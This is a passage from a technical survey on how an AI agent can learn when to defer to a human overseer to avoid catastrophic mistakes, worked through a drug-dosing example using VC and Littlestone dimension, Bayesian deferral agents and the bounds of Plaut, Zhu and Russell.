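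*When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) adapted the method to cases that an adversary picks. The agent runs one copy of Littlestone's optimal learner for each class on the list. It always follows the copy with the lowest score, which is the number of mistakes the copy has made plus its class's position on the list.

Suppose the physician's policy is in class k, which has Littlestone dimension d. Copy k makes at most d mistakes, so its score never rises above d + k. The agent therefore never follows a copy beyond position d + k, and it drops any copy whose score rises above d + k. At most d + k copies can cause mistakes, each at most d + k times, so the agent makes at most (d + k)² mistakes.

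For example, let class 1 contain the whole-number cut-offs from 0 to 100, class 2 those with at most one decimal place, and so on. If the physician's cut-off is a whole number, then d = 6 and the agent makes at most 49 mistakes. With one decimal place, the limit is 121, and with five it is 841. Every cut-off with finitely many decimal places has a finite limit, but no single limit holds for all of them.

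If the cut-off can be any real number, even this guarantee fails. Lu proved that an agent can make only finitely many mistakes for every policy in a class exactly when the class splits into a sequence of classes, each with finite Littlestone dimension. Any infinite set of cut-offs has infinite Littlestone dimension, so each class in the sequence would have to be finite, and a sequence of finite classes cannot together contain all the real cut-offs.

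A guarantee that an agent will make only finitely many mistakes does not make it safe if the number has no known limit. Even after a million correct decisions, the agent cannot tell whether it has made its last mistake, because the physician's policy may belong to a class further down the list. Its designers cannot work out how cautious it should be, since that depends on how many mistakes are still to come. Lu's learner also sees the right answer after every prediction, whereas an agent that asks less and less often would not.

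### Rules with short descriptions

One can also measure the complexity of the physician's own rule by the number of bits in its shortest description in some fixed language. There are 2^(b+1) − 1 strings of at most b bits, so the class of all rules with descriptions that short has VC and Littlestone dimension at most b. A short rule therefore belongs to a small class that can be specified in advance. A rule from a small class may still have no short description. For example, a cut-off with endless random decimals has no finite description, although the class of all cut-offs has VC dimension 1.

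Bayesian methods replace the number of bits with a *prior weight*, the probability that the agent gives each policy before it has any answers. A rule of b bits might get a weight proportional to 2^(−b). If the policies are deterministic, the majority vote behind the counting bound also works with weighted votes. An agent that follows the weighted vote makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, where w is the prior weight of the true policy. If that weight is one in a thousand, the agent makes at most 9 mistakes.

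This logarithm is encouraging, but the known guarantees for Bayesian agents that must avoid traps depend far more steeply on prior weight. Kosoy's agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. The advisor must be "sane", meaning she never takes an action that leads into a trap and takes an optimal action with at least some small probability. Any action she might take in a given state is therefore safe there.

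Kosoy's algorithm divides time into intervals and, at the start of each, draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs. It then follows a policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses that it has not yet discarded as too improbable. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take the action, the agent delegates the decision to her.

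In this model, each step's reward counts γ times as much as the last, with γ slightly below 1, so the agent in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Up to logarithms and factors that do not involve N or γ, its average regret is at most N^(3/2) (1 − γ)^(1/4), and it delegates about N^(3/2) / (1 − γ)^(1/4) times. If N doubles, the agent has to look 64 times as far ahead to keep the same regret bound. Adding one item to a checklist doubles the number of possible checklists, so it also requires looking 64 times as far ahead, even though it raises the dimension by only one. Some of this dependence on N may come from the proof, since Kosoy first bounded the average regret over all hypotheses and then multiplied by N to cover the worst one.

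*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite sequence of hypotheses, which can include every world that a program could simulate. The true world and the mentor's policy must both be among the agent's hypotheses. The agent collects its most probable world models until their total probability reaches β, then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. It tends to defer to its mentor when it thinks she might achieve much more than that worst-case result.

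The safety proof uses an altered model of the true world, which matches it until some event occurs, such as the first lethal overdose, and gives no reward afterward. Until the event, the altered model fits every observation as well as the true world does, so no evidence can count against it. As long as the agent still considers this model, any policy that causes the event at once has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will choose something else or defer.

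The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/v, where v is the prior weight of the altered model. If that model takes 40 bits to describe, v is about 10⁻¹². To keep the risk below 1%, the agent may then leave out only about one part in 10¹⁴ of its beliefs. The bound depends on how briefly the world and the catastrophe can be described, not on the complexity of the physician's rule. But Cohen and Hutter show only that the agent eventually does as well as its mentor and that its probability of asking approaches zero, without saying how soon.

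In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the simplicity of the overseer's rule is again what matters. The agent imitates an overseer who may act partly at random. It considers a policy only if the policy's current weight is at least α times the combined weight of all the policies ranked at or above it. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these policies gives that action, and asks the overseer with the remaining probability. If one policy gives the full dose 90% of the time and another 70%, and both otherwise give the reduced dose, the agent gives the full dose with probability 70%, gives the reduced dose with probability 10%, and asks with probability 20%.

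The true policy, with prior weight w, remains among the serious ones throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α has to be well below w. With A possible actions, the cubes of the agent's query probabilities, added up over all time, have an expected total of at most

A (24/w + 12) / α³.

Since α has to shrink along with w, the bound grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/w. With two doses, w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁹. An agent could ask about every patient a hospital will ever treat and still stay within it.

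The agent did much better in a small simulation, where it picked restaurants for the three clients of a travel agency. It had 531,441 possible models of the overseer. Each run lasted 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. Across 20 runs, the agent asked the overseer about 487 times on average, and no client left. Cohen and colleagues call the fourth-power dependence a weakness and do not know whether a better bound is possible.

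Plaut and colleagues object that Kosoy's method has to compute a posterior (the updated probabilities of all the hypotheses), which is intractable without strong assumptions such as a finite list of hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter concede the same about their own agent. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda can make theirs computable by admitting only programs that run in linear time, though it might still be far too slow to use. The objection is fair, but it also applies to some methods based on dimension. Littlestone's algorithm, for instance, has to compute the dimensions of two groups of policies for every new case. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm also needs the exact distances between cases, which the Bayesian agents don't.

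More awkwardly, the designers have to set α below the weight of a policy they do not know. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda have no general advice on how to estimate that weight, which also depends on the language used to describe the policies, and they see no clear reason to prefer one language to another.

### A simple rule for when to ask

An agent can sometimes know when to consult the overseer without knowing her rule. Suppose it checks prescriptions that combine two drugs. Of 1,000 possible pairs, the physician overseeing it would refuse 20. All 20 are among the 100 pairs that include a blood thinner.

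If the agent tries to learn her verdicts, a natural policy class contains every policy that refuses at most 20 pairs. This class shatters any set of 20 pairs but no set of 21, because no policy in it refuses all 21, so its VC dimension is 20. Its Littlestone dimension is also 20, since an agent that approves each pair until someone corrects it on that pair makes at most 20 mistakes, though each mistake lets a dangerous combination reach a patient.

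Now suppose the designers list 50 families, one of which contains every pair the physician would refuse. Each family gives a rule of the form "ask about this family and approve everything else". A class of 50 rules has dimension at most 5. Naming one of the families takes 6 bits, compared with about 138 to specify which 20 of the 1,000 pairs are dangerous. With the right rule, the agent asks about 100 pairs and the physician approves 80 of them, so the simpler rule leads to 80 needless queries. The agent makes these queries only once if it remembers her answers and she does not change her mind.

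The agent still has to find the right family without approving a dangerous pair, so it begins by asking about every pair. A refusal eliminates every family that does not contain the refused pair. An approval eliminates nothing, because the right family also contains 80 harmless pairs. If all pairs turn up equally often, the first refusal comes after about 50 queries on average. If each pair belongs to five families, that refusal leaves only five. Together they contain at most 496 pairs, and the agent can approve all other pairs without asking.

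This procedure is safe at every stage if the designers' assumption is correct. But if the physician would also refuse a pair outside the right family, the agent will eventually approve that pair without asking her.

### Errors in one direction

In the drug example, the agent can tolerate needless queries but not wrongful approvals. Learning with such unequal errors is called *reliable learning*. *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (Kanade and Thaler, 2014) gives the definition, which comes from earlier work by Kalai and co-authors. Applied to approvals, it requires the agent to find a policy that wrongly approves in at most a share ε of cases. The policy may needlessly withhold approval at most ε more often than the best policy among those in the class that never wrongly approve. If all the drug pairs are equally common, that best policy needlessly withholds approval in 8% of cases.

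Designers can achieve this with familiar tools. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) suggests giving extra weight to dangerous examples in training, or approving only the cases where a classifier is most confident. But an agent that meets the definition may still wrongly approve a fraction ε of cases, which may be too many when errors are lethal.

Leslie Valiant's original learning model of 1984 was stricter. The learner sees only examples that the physician would approve, may ask about any other case, and must learn a policy that never wrongly approves. The policy may miss a share ε of the cases it could have approved. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) shows that a low VC dimension is not enough for learning in this model. Suppose at most one of infinitely many cases is dangerous. The class has VC dimension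 1, but however many cases the learner asks about, the dangerous one may be among the others. The hospital's single patient with an allergy poses almost the same problem, because the one mistake that identifies the patient might kill them.

The agent can avoid wrongful approvals by approving only what every remaining policy approves. As *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) explains, this works because the true policy is always among those remaining. The resulting policy may not belong to the original class, however, so one has to measure a larger class, the *intersection closure*, which also contains every policy that one can form in this way. If the closure has VC dimension D, Hanneke and colleagues prove that the agent needs at most about

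(D + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples and questions, apart from logarithmic factors.

By this measure, the two ways of handling the drug pairs differ much more. If the agent knows only that the physician refuses at most 20 pairs, then for any set of pairs, there is a group of possible policies that all approve the pairs in that set and no others in common. The closure therefore has dimension 1,000, the number of pairs. If the agent has the list of families, it withholds approval from some combination of the 50 families, so there are at most 2^50 possible policies and D is at most 50.

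Letting the agent ask questions can also make an otherwise unlearnable class learnable. Hanneke and colleagues show that an agent cannot learn half-spaces in two or more dimensions, such as the rule of a physician who weighs several test results, from approved examples alone. It can learn them if it may also ask questions, and the number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of tests. But the agent must be able to ask about invented patients, and in the hospital it asks only about the patient in front of it.

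### Learning to defer

So far the agent has treated the physician's answer as correct. Research on *learning to defer* drops this assumption and compares both the physician's and the machine's answers with the true outcome. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains a classifier, which makes decisions, and a rejector, which chooses whether the classifier or the expert decides. If all errors are equally bad, the ideal rejector defers to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess.

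They illustrate the benefit of training the classifier and rejector together with a population of two groups. In the larger group, the correct decisions follow a boundary too complicated for any half-space to match, but the expert gets them all right. In the smaller group, a half-space works well. A half-space classifier trained on everyone fits neither group. If it is trained only on the smaller group, and a second half-space, the rejector, sends the larger group to the expert, no system could do better. Although the correct decisions are complicated, with n measurements the classifier and the rejector each come from a class of VC dimension only n + 1.

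Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, analyse how much the system loses if its designers train the classifier first, ignoring the expert, and add the rejector later. Let the class of classifiers have VC dimension c and the class of rejectors r. For the best choice of classes with these dimensions, the worst-case extra error lies between 1/(c + 1) and r/c. With c = 13 and r = 5, that is between 7 and 38 percentage points. The loss shrinks as the class of classifiers gets richer, because a flexible classifier gains less from specializing in the cases the expert finds hard.

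However, training in two stages can save the expert's time. A hospital may have thousands of records of what happened to patients but only a few hundred that include the physician's opinion. Charusaie and colleagues show that if the class of classifiers contains the best possible one, the first stage can train the classifier on records without her opinion. Her opinions are then needed only to train the rejector, so the number required depends on the complexity of the rejector class, whereas training the two together requires enough for both classes. With either method, the number grows as log(1/ε)/ε².

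These results apply to independent cases from a fixed population, with the expert's answers collected in advance. More recent work, such as *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), considers cases that arrive one at a time. The bounds of Charusaie and colleagues also limit only the average error rate, in which a lethal dose counts the same as a slightly wasteful one.

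## Why an arbitrary overseer cannot be learned safely

If the designers cannot name a limited class of policies that is sure to contain the physician's rule, the agent has to treat every policy as possible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that such an agent cannot be safe in general if its queries are sublinear, meaning that it asks for help less and less often. For any algorithm with sublinear queries and any long run, there is a physician who never endangers a patient herself but whose agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. As the run gets longer, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe tends to 0 while hers stays at 1, so the worst-case regret tends to 1, its largest possible value.

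This is Corollary 4.1.1 in the version of the paper published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. It follows from Theorem 4.1, which compares the logarithms of the two chances. In the worst case, the gap between them grows at least in proportion to

L √(T / (Q + 1)),

where L is the constant from local generalization and Q is the expected number of queries. For an agent that asks √T questions, this grows like the fourth root of T. It stays bounded only if the agent keeps asking about a fixed share of its patients.

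The theorem holds even when patients arrive independently, each described by one number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with no adversary picking them and with dangers that never change. It also holds even if the agent knows L and has unlimited computing power.

### Coin flips along a line

We rescale the kidney score to run from 0 to 1 and divide this range into f sections of equal width. For each section, a separate flip of a fair coin determines whether the full or the reduced dose is safe. The physician knows the result of every flip and always gives the safe dose. The agent may know where the sections lie, but not the results of the flips.

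The proof makes the wrong dose as harmful as it can. Local generalization sets the limit, because a patient just across the boundary may safely receive the other dose, and that dose must then be nearly safe on this side too. The risk therefore starts at zero on the boundary and rises at rate L towards the middle of the section. For a patient with score x, in a section with midpoint m, the wrong dose avoids catastrophe with probability

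1 − L(1/(2f) − |x − m|).

The risk is L/(2f) at the midpoint and L/(4f) on average.

Local generalization holds for every sequence of coin flips. Two patients who need different doses are in different sections, so they are at least as far apart as either one is from the edge of their own section. Giving one of them the other's dose adds a risk of L times that patient's distance to the edge, which is within the limit. Both doses are harmless at every boundary, so each coin can land either way regardless of how the neighbouring coins land, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

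### Choosing the number of sections

With a million patients, 10,000 sections, 1,000 queries and L = 1, the queries reach at most 1,000 sections, so the agent can only guess in at least 9,000. About 900,000 patients fall in those sections, and about 450,000 of them get the wrong dose, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. These risks add up to 11.25, so the probability that the agent completes the run without a catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or roughly 1 in 77,000.

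No single decision in this example looks reckless. Even at the midpoint of a section, the wrong dose causes a catastrophe only once in 20,000 times. The agent fails because it takes this kind of risk hundreds of thousands of times.

The result depends on the number of sections. The next table uses the same million patients and 1,000 queries, and assumes that the agent makes its queries early and in different sections.

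| Sections | Sections without a query | Wrong doses | Average risk of a wrong dose | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 in 4,000 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 250,000 | 1 in 8,000 | less than 1 in 10 trillion |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 450,000 | 1 in 40,000 | about 1 in 77,000 |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 495,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 999,000 | 499,500 | 1 in 4,000,000 | 88% |

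With only 1,000 sections, the agent can learn the whole rule by asking once in each. With a million sections, it knows almost nothing, but each mistake hardly matters. Even if every patient sat exactly at a midpoint and got the wrong dose, the agent would avoid catastrophe with probability about e^(−1/2), or 61%. In general, setting f(T) = T keeps this probability at about e^(−L/2) or more, however long the run.

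For the agent to fail in the long run, the number of sections f(T) must therefore grow faster than the number of queries, so that most sections contain no query, and more slowly than T, so that the small risks add up. These risks then sum to about LT/(8f), which grows without limit. Plaut, Zhu and Russell set f(T) = √(QT), which meets both conditions whenever the number of queries is sublinear. In the example, this gives about 31,600 sections and a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Fewer sections would lower that chance further, but the proof only requires it to approach zero as T grows.

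An agent that asked 10,000 questions instead of 1,000 could learn all of the rule with 10,000 sections, but it would be asking the physician about roughly 1% of its patients. If the physician's rule had 20,000 sections, the agent would again have only about a 4% chance of avoiding catastrophe. In the theorem, the number of sections grows with the number of queries, so a larger sublinear budget is met with a more complicated rule.

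### From an estimate to a proof

So far the argument has relied on averages, but a proof must also rule out the agent usually being lucky. Plaut, Zhu and Russell look only at patients in the middle half of each section, where the wrong dose carries a risk of at least L/(4f). In a section without queries, the agent gives one of the two doses at least half the time. The coin makes that dose the wrong one with probability one half, independently of the other sections, so that dose is very unlikely to be wrong in fewer than a quarter of these sections.

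This counting leaves out much of the harm. For the run with 10,000 sections, the total is only a sixteenth of the 11.25 in the estimate. This shows that, with probability at least 99.8%, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most about 50%. But the full sum grows without limit, so a sixteenth of it does too, and the chance still tends to zero.

The last step removes the coin flips. If the agent does badly on average over all possible sequences of flips, it must do at least that badly on some sequence. A physician who follows that sequence has a fixed policy and never acts at random.

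The complexity of her rule depends on the number of sections, f(T). If we pick one patient from each section, every way of assigning doses to these f(T) patients matches some sequence of coin flips, so the class shatters them. It cannot shatter f(T) + 1 patients, because two of them would share a section and always get the same dose. The VC dimension is therefore exactly f(T), which grows without limit as the runs get longer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also prove that the agent could be safe if the VC dimension stayed bounded.

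Some classes of infinite VC dimension can still be learned safely. Suppose the physician decides arbitrarily for patients who score exactly 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and gives everybody else the full dose. The class of such rules has infinite VC dimension. But if scores are uniformly distributed, the probability of meeting any of these patients is zero, so an agent that always gives the full dose is as safe as the physician. VC dimension counts the cases on which the policies can differ freely, but it does not measure how often those cases occur or how much harm a mistake does in them.

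### Real rules that resemble coin flips

The construction is far-fetched as a description of a rule based on one number. On the original scale from 0 to 100, each of the 10,000 sections is a hundredth of a point wide, which is finer than a kidney test can measure, and no physician changes the dose about 5,000 times across the scale.

When the physician looks at many numbers, the same problem arises without anyone having to tell a score of 48.01 from 48.02. Suppose she classifies nine test results as low, normal or high and decides separately for each of the 19,683 combinations. Each test has a scale from 0 to 1, divided into three equal ranges, and the wrong dose is again as harmful as local generalization allows with L = 1. The sections are now wide enough that a wrong dose carries an average risk of catastrophe of about 1 in 60. After 1,000 queries about randomly drawn patients, the agent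 has seen about 5% of the combinations. If it then stops asking, it has less than 1 chance in 2,000 of treating the next 1,000 patients without a catastrophe. Real patients are not spread evenly over all the combinations, which would help the agent.

Some correct answers follow no pattern. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) distinguish arbitrary facts, whose truth a language model cannot work out from its training data, from systematic ones, such as the results of arithmetic. They prove that a well-calibrated model must invent arbitrary facts at a certain rate, regardless of its architecture or how clean its data is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats such facts as a special case of high VC dimension. Its standard example is birthdays. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone guess the next person's, and 364 of the possible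 answers are wrong.

A hospital has facts of this kind too, such as which patients are allergic to a drug or have refused a treatment in writing. If the agent cannot see these facts, the physician's answers will look arbitrary. If each case description includes them, short rules such as "never give a drug to a patient who is allergic to it" may account for the answers. Whether a rule resembles coin flips therefore depends partly on what the agent can see.

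The agent can also estimate how much it has yet to encounter. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* bases its lower bound on the share of prompts that appear only once in the training data, an idea that goes back to an estimator by Alan Turing. If 300 of the last 1,000 prescriptions contained a drug combination that appeared only once among them, about 30% of future prescriptions will contain a combination not found in those 1,000. If the right answer for each combination is arbitrary, the agent has no basis for answering in those cases.

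Some arbitrary rules are less dangerous than one set by fair coin flips. Suppose the full dose is safe in 99% of the 10,000 sections, and the exceptions are scattered at random. An agent that gives the full dose wherever it hasn't asked is wrong about 9,000 times, instead of 450,000 under coin flips, and it avoids catastrophe with probability 80%. Over longer runs with more sections, that probability still tends to zero. Coin flips also leave the agent without a safe default. If the reduced dose were harmless for everyone, the agent could give it whenever it was in doubt.

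### A worst case and one actual physician

The theorem is relevant even if a hospital's one physician is not the worst possible, because within the class of coin-flip rules, the agent does about equally badly on nearly every sequence of flips. It is weak as a warning, however, because nobody believes the physician's rule is equally likely to be any of these sequences. Designers who can say which rules are more plausible have information that the agent in the theorem lacks.

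The proof also constructs a more complicated worst physician for each longer run, rather than a single physician who defeats the agent over every number of patients. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove, in Theorems D.2 and D.3, that if the physician's dose changes only a limited number of times along the line, an agent can be safe with a sublinear number of queries, even when an adversary picks the patients.

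For a physician with 10,000 sections and L = 1, the bounds let an agent keep the total risk below 1% over a trillion patients while asking about at most 0.7% of them. Over a million patients, the same calculation allows up to seven million queries, so the agent could ask about every patient and stay within the bound. Learnability in the limit may therefore be of little use to a hospital that will never treat enough patients.

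*A Theory of Universal Learning* analyses learning from independent draws when the physician and the population stay fixed as the number of answers n grows. If a class shatters an infinitely deep mistake tree, as cut-offs on the real line do, then for every learning method there is some physician and population for which the expected error rate is at least 1/(32n) for infinitely many n. If it shatters no such tree, the error rate can fall exponentially. A single physician can therefore prevent the error rate from falling faster than about 1/n, but this is much milder than in the coin-flip theorem, where the agent keeps guessing wrongly in about half of nearly all cases.

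### When one mistake is enough

In the coin-flip construction, local generalization makes each mistake almost harmless, but the agent fails because it makes too many. Theorem E.2 of Plaut, Zhu and Russell drops local generalization, so a single wrong dose can be fatal. The agent then fails even if the physician's rule is very simple.

The physician gives the full dose to patients whose scores fall in one interval and the reduced dose to everyone else, and any other choice of dose causes a catastrophe. Intervals have VC dimension 2, and the scores are again uniform, so the inputs are as smooth as possible. The proof divides the line into f sections and picks one at random to be the physician's interval.

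With 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, the agent has at least a 90% chance of never asking about the hidden section. If it never asks and gives the reduced dose in every section it hasn't asked about, the first of the roughly 100 patients (out of a million) who fall in the hidden section gets a fatal dose. If it instead tries the full dose in one of those sections, the chance that it has picked the hidden one is at most about 1 in 9,000. Either way, the agent causes a catastrophe with probability of about 90%. As the runs get longer, f again grows faster than the number of queries and more slowly than T, so the probability of catastrophe tends to 1.

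By the usual standards of learning theory, this problem would be easy, because an agent that never gave the full dose would be wrong about only one patient in 10,000. A low VC dimension can keep mistakes rare, but some other assumption has to limit the harm each one does. Plaut, Zhu and Russell use local generalization for this and suggest that Bayesian inference might replace it.

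## How a bounded dimension makes safe learning possible

No agent that makes sublinearly many queries can be safe with the physician who follows coin flips, because the class of rules she might follow has infinite dimension. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that an agent can be safe if the policy class has finite Littlestone dimension, even when an adversary picks every case, or if the class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth. Both results require that the physician's policy belong to the class and that local generalization hold. Under these conditions, the agent's total regret and the share of cases in which it asks both go to zero as the planned run gets longer.

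Plaut and colleagues later generalized the proof to work with any online learner that makes few enough mistakes. Unless otherwise noted, the algorithm and bounds below come from that later paper.

### Two reasons to ask

The agent starts with a long but finite list of policies that stands in for the whole class. For the kidney score, the list might contain a million evenly spaced cut-offs. All policies on the list begin with the same weight. The agent then deals with each patient as follows:

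1. It proposes a dose, picking at random in proportion to the total weight of the policies that prescribe each one.
2. It searches its stored answers for the most similar patient to whom the physician gave that same dose. If there is none within a distance ρ, it asks her, gives the dose she names and stores her answer.
3. If there is one, it gives the proposed dose.
4. Whether or not the patient is familiar, it also asks with a small probability k/T, in order to learn. It then multiplies the weight of every policy that disagrees with her by 1/e, or about 0.37.

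The doses must match in the second step because each answer is evidence only about the dose the physician chose. Suppose she gave the reduced dose to a patient who scored 48, and the next patient scores 48.1. If the agent proposes the reduced dose, local generalization guarantees that this dose is nearly safe. If it proposes the full dose, the earlier answer does not show whether that is safe, and the nearest patient to whom she gave the full dose may have scored 70. In that case the agent asks the physician, even though it has just asked her about an almost identical patient.

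The agent changes the weights only after queries that it makes at random times, not after those prompted by an unfamiliar patient, because the proof requires a fair sample of all the patients. Unfamiliar patients are an unusual group, and a policy that does well on them may do badly on everyone else.

When the agent asks about a familiar patient in order to learn, it gives its own proposed dose even if the physician has just named the other dose. This is because the proof treats this part of the agent as an ordinary online learner, which receives the right answer only after acting. A hospital would want the agent to follow the physician's answer, and in the version by Plaut, Zhu and Russell it does.

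### Many mistakes, each nearly harmless

The dimension limits how often the agent proposes the wrong dose. Suppose first that the agent sees the correct dose after every patient. Its expected number of mistakes is then at most about 1.6 times the sum of the number of mistakes the best policy on the list makes and the natural logarithm of the list's length.

For a class of VC dimension d, a list of at most (41T)^d policies can include, for every policy in the class, a stand-in that differs from it in at most a fraction 1/T of cases under the baseline distribution. The logarithm of the list's length is at most d log(41T). With σ-smooth inputs, the physician's stand-in disagrees with her in at most a fraction 1/(σT) of cases, or 1/σ cases over the whole run. Together, these two quantities give the mistake bound of order d log T + 1/σ for smooth inputs.

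The real agent updates its weights after only about k of the T cases. It makes on the order of d log k + 1/σ mistakes on those k cases. Since those cases are a random sample, it makes about T/k times as many mistakes over the whole run. Plaut and colleagues call this step a *reduction*, because it turns learning from a few answers into the easier problem of learning from all of them. It works for any learner whose mistake bound grows more and more slowly as the number of cases increases. Against a full adversary, Littlestone's optimal learner can replace the weighted vote, and d is then the Littlestone dimension.

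A second reduction turns few mistakes into little danger. The agent acts on its own proposal only if the physician has chosen the same dose for a patient within distance ρ, so each mistake adds a risk of at most Lρ. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe can therefore fall short of hers by at most about

Lρ × (T/k) × (d log k + 1/σ).

With n features per case, Plaut and colleagues set ρ = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Let D be the greatest distance between any two cases in the run. Apart from constant factors, the guarantees are then

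Regret(T) ≤ L T^(−1/(2n+2)) (d log T + 1/σ),

Queries(T) ≤ T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) (d + 1/σ + D^n),

where the terms in 1/σ drop out for a full adversary. The exponents in the earlier paper by Plaut, Zhu and Russell are −1/(2n+1) for regret and (4n+1)/(4n+2) for queries, so that agent asks more often in return for slightly lower regret.

The next table applies the method to cut-offs on a score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It sets n, d, L, σ and all constant factors to one. The last three columns are upper limits.

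| Patients | Queries made in order to learn | Mistakes | Added risk of each | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 32,000 (3.2%) | 360 | 1 in 1,000 | 36% |
| 1 billion | 5.6 million (0.6%) | 2,900 | 1 in 32,000 | 9% |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion (0.1%) | 22,000 | 1 in 1 million | 2% |

The limit on the number of mistakes grows roughly as the fourth root of T, the length of the run, but the risk of each mistake falls as one over the square root of T, so the total still shrinks. An L of 0.001 per point on the original scale, as in the running example, would make the totals ten times smaller.

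### Why the agent stops meeting unfamiliar patients

The agent also has to ask whenever a patient is unfamiliar, and the proof must show that this becomes rare. Any two unfamiliar patients for whom it correctly proposed the full dose must be more than ρ apart, since otherwise the stored answer about the first would have made the second familiar. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ρ = 0.001, there can be at most 1,000 such patients. The same argument applies to the reduced dose.

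Unfamiliar patients for whom the agent proposed the wrong dose may lie closer together, but they can't outnumber the wrong proposals. In the table's first row, unfamiliar patients therefore add at most a few thousand queries to the 32,000.

With n features, the number of patients who can all be more than ρ apart grows like (D/ρ)^n. The agent doesn't need to know in advance how widely the cases will spread, because it asks more often if they spread further.

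### The price of more features

For a million cases, the term T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) is about 32,000 when n = 1 and about 534,000 when n = 10. An agent that sees ten test results would thus ask about more than half of its patients just to learn. The guarantee would still be useless, because with d = 10 the bound on regret is about 74, and regret can never exceed 1.

Ten dimensions leave much more room for unfamiliar cases than one. To keep the number of these cases below a million, the agent must treat patients up to 0.28 apart as similar, compared with 0.001 for a single score. Each mistake may then add a large risk. The factor D^n makes this worse because two patients with ten results between 0 and 1 can be √10 apart, so D^n is (√10)^10, or 100,000.

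The same simplifications let us calculate how long a run has to be before the bound on regret falls below 1%.

| VC dimension | One feature | Ten features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁴ cases | 10⁹⁶ cases |
| 10 | 3 × 10¹⁸ cases | 10¹²⁰ cases |

For a run of fixed length, the bound on regret grows linearly with d, so doubling the complexity of the rule about doubles the bound. To keep the bound fixed as d grows, however, T has to grow like (d log T)^(2n+2). The number of features, n, is in the exponent, so it matters much more than the dimension of the class. For example, a physician who compares a weighted sum of ten test results with a threshold is using a simple rule, from a class of VC dimension 11, but her case is close to the worst in the table.

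These figures depend on how the designers set ρ and k, and the proof allows other settings. In the earlier example of a single cut-off and a million patients, if the agent asks about 50,000 patients in order to learn and ρ = 1/25,000, the total added risk is at most about 1%, or about 2% with the constants from the proof. The agent asks about at most roughly 7.5% of the patients in total. A real hospital could therefore achieve the guarantee for a rule based on one number.

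With ten features (d = 10), a run would still need to contain around 10⁶² cases, even if the agent may ask about a fifth of its patients and we ignore the factor D^n.

Plaut and colleagues point out that their bound has the same exponent, (2n+1)/(2n+2), as Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 bound for environments that have infinitely many situations but let an agent recover from every error. Irreversible harm therefore does not cause this exponent. Both methods have to cover an n-dimensional space with examples.

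Results may be better in practice for two reasons. First, the proof allows patients to be spread through the whole space, but real test results tend to rise and fall together, so fewer answers may be enough to make most patients familiar. Second, the agent in the theorem starts with no data, but a large file of the physician's past decisions could cover much of the space before the agent treats anyone. Plaut and colleagues expect this would improve the bounds significantly.

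### When actions change later cases

In a real hospital, the doses the agent gives today affect the patients it sees next month. If it gives too many reduced doses, for example, surviving bacteria may spread through the ward and make later infections harder to treat. The ward should then be compared with how it would have been if the physician had treated everyone herself, as in the first definition of regret above.

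Plaut and colleagues prove that the same algorithm also does well by this standard. They split the regret into two parts by asking what the physician would earn if she acted in the agent's situations. The first part is what the agent loses by reaching worse situations than hers, and the second is what it loses by acting worse than she would in its own situations.

The proof uses the catastrophe guarantee to limit the first part. The agent never sees μ, so the guarantee holds for every μ that satisfies local generalization, and the proof can use a convenient one. It defines μₜ(s, a) as the probability that action a in situation s leads into a chosen set of situations, such as those in which the ward is free of resistant bacteria. "Catastrophe" then means ending up outside that set.

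If the added risks sum to at most R, the guarantee implies that the agent's mistakes together lower the probability of being in the set by at most R. The proof allows a different set at every step, so this holds for any set at any time. The agent's situation therefore has almost the same probability distribution as the physician's throughout the run.

Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, being in the wrong situations costs the agent at most R per step on average, or TR in all. Acting worse within a situation costs at most 1 per mistake, which is a smaller term. The regret is then at most of the order of

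L T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) (d log T + 1/σ).

This total grows with T, but the average loss per step goes to zero. The catastrophe bound has to be so strict because an agent that enters Hell at the start loses nearly T. Even a 1% risk of this makes its expected loss about 1% of everything it could have earned, however long the run.

The argument works because the guarantee covers all choices of μ at once, including those that count a missed opportunity as a catastrophe. Avoiding catastrophe in one particular hospital would not be enough, because an agent that never treated anybody would avoid giving lethal doses but do no good.

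Two assumptions become more demanding in this setting. Local generalization must now cover everything that might happen next, so if the agent repeats the physician's action from a similar case, the probability of any later event can change by at most L times the distance between the cases. Smoothness also becomes a condition on the environment, because the next situation must be drawn from a spread-out distribution whatever the agent does. In a game like chess, where each move leads to exactly one position, σ would be tiny and the VC bound useless, so the agent would need a class with finite Littlestone dimension.

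### Cut-offs against an adversary

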